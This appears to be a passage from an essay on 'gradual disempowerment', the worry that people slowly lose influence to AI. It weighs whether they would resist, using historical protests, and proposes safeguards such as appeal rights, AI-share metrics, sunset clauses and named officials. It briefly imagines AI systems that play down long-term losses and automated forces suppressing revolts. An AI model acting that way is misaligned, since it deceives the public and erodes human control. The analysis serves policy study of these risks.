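In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence to AI treat people as onlookers. In these scenarios, each change reinforces the decline and nobody organizes to stop it. But people have often organized against new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt its training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules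 on its use. Jedlička expects more resistance because many of the workers AI could displace are skilled professionals well placed to organize.

He also argues that people respond to their interpretation of events. If the public blames AI for a round of layoffs, it matters less whether AI really caused them. This weakens the argument that a loss without a clear culprit can't mobilize people, because they may find someone or something to blame, as the American militia groups of the 1990s seem to have done.

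However, Jedlička's examples mostly concern jobs and pay. A textile worker could see the machine and knew who owned it. These cases show that people resist some effects of technology, but not that they would resist losing influence while getting richer. He also chose episodes in which people did resist, and he concedes that early machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. The 2026 votes against data centers have a similar limitation, since many opponents worried about electricity, water or noise.

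His argument about differences between countries may be more relevant. He expects AI to spread at different speeds because the United States, the European Union and China regulate it differently. People in a country that had handed many decisions to AI could then compare themselves with people in one that had not, much as Rhode Islanders in 1842 could compare their voting rights with those in neighboring states. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for measuring how well a society's institutions serve people, but a country that had kept more decisions in human hands could provide a rough one.

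In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks whether people could respond to these problems as they emerge. A sudden takeover might leave no time, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help. Somebody would have to notice the loss, but perhaps only the organized groups and politicians that Galvin and Hacker expect to lead fights against policy drift.

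Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose influence if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Capital owners would receive the income that now goes to workers, so power would more likely pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. People would probably find this easier to resent than a loss shared by everyone, because they could compare themselves with a visible elite, as the young protesters in Nepal did, and would know whom to blame.

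Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI may not be bad. If AI systems reliably served people's interests, they might make better decisions and give people more effective control over their lives, so it would be reasonable not to protest. But when he tries to construct the strongest version of the theory, he imagines people choosing AI systems that play down the long-term losses and treating anyone who warns about those losses as a threat to their status.

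People might object sooner if someone openly proposed letting AI govern society, because that would mean giving up power deliberately. In gradual disempowerment, however, people lose influence largely by letting AI complete tasks, such as driving a car. They could overwhelmingly reject government by AI and still let it do one more piece of the council's work each year.

### Feeling the loss too late

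Even if people eventually feel the loss, they may have less power to reverse it by then. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a strike does little harm to an employer who can use AI instead. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less to fear from their refusal to cooperate. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to attack a crowd, but automated forces might not, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts.

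People might have little time left to force a change once they react. In the invented economy, suppose they react only after their share has fallen by 30 points, and can force a change only while they control more than half of the economy. They would react in year 12 and lose that ability in year 16. If they reacted only after a fall of 40 points, they would do so just as they lost that ability.

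All of this is a forecast. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues too readily assume that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolt. Revolts also depend on more than the balance of force, since repression can provoke protest as well as end it, as it did in El Salvador.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that compensating people for lost wages would give the state economic leverage over citizens who lived on its payments. The history of American benefits supports this only partly. Welfare recipients took little part in politics, but Social Security pensioners, who also depended on the government, became the most active age group. A basic income might therefore strengthen people's ability to resist if everyone received a known amount as a right, but weaken it if officials could decide who deserved the money.

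### What could make the loss felt

The cases of pensions, wages and protests suggest that four things could make people feel this forgone gain as a loss: a legal right, a published measure, a dated decision and a named decision-maker. Nobody has tested this inference on human influence over AI.

A legal right would give people something specific to lose. For example, a law could entitle anyone refused a benefit to have a person decide the appeal. Removing that right would take a visible act, just as cutting an indexed minimum wage would take a vote. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they warn that companies will have more reason to evade such rules as complying becomes more expensive. A right that people seldom use may also have few defenders. In 1989 Congress repealed Medicare's unlimited hospital coverage without much protest from the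 people who lost it.

A published measure could make slow change easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital, as well as the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A threshold might attract more attention than a trend, as the poverty line did for the minimum wage. "AI now makes most lending decisions" is easier to understand than a rise from 47 to 51 percent. But experts would argue about what counts as a decision, and there is little evidence that crossing a threshold makes people act.

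Governments could let an agency use AI for a particular purpose for only five years at a time. Its authority would end unless legislators voted to renew it, so inaction would return the decisions to people. Each renewal would also give opponents a date to organize around and a recorded vote to criticize. One weakness is that parties can blame each other for a lapse, as Republicans and Democrats could when the health insurance subsidies expired.

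People would have someone to direct their anger at if an official had to sign each decision to use AI and answer for the results. Politicians who want to avoid blame have a reason to prefer that no one is named, because "the system decided" is a convenient excuse. Even with a named official, people would be angry only if they disliked the outcome, and a resident who got a building permit in two days instead of two months might thank the official.
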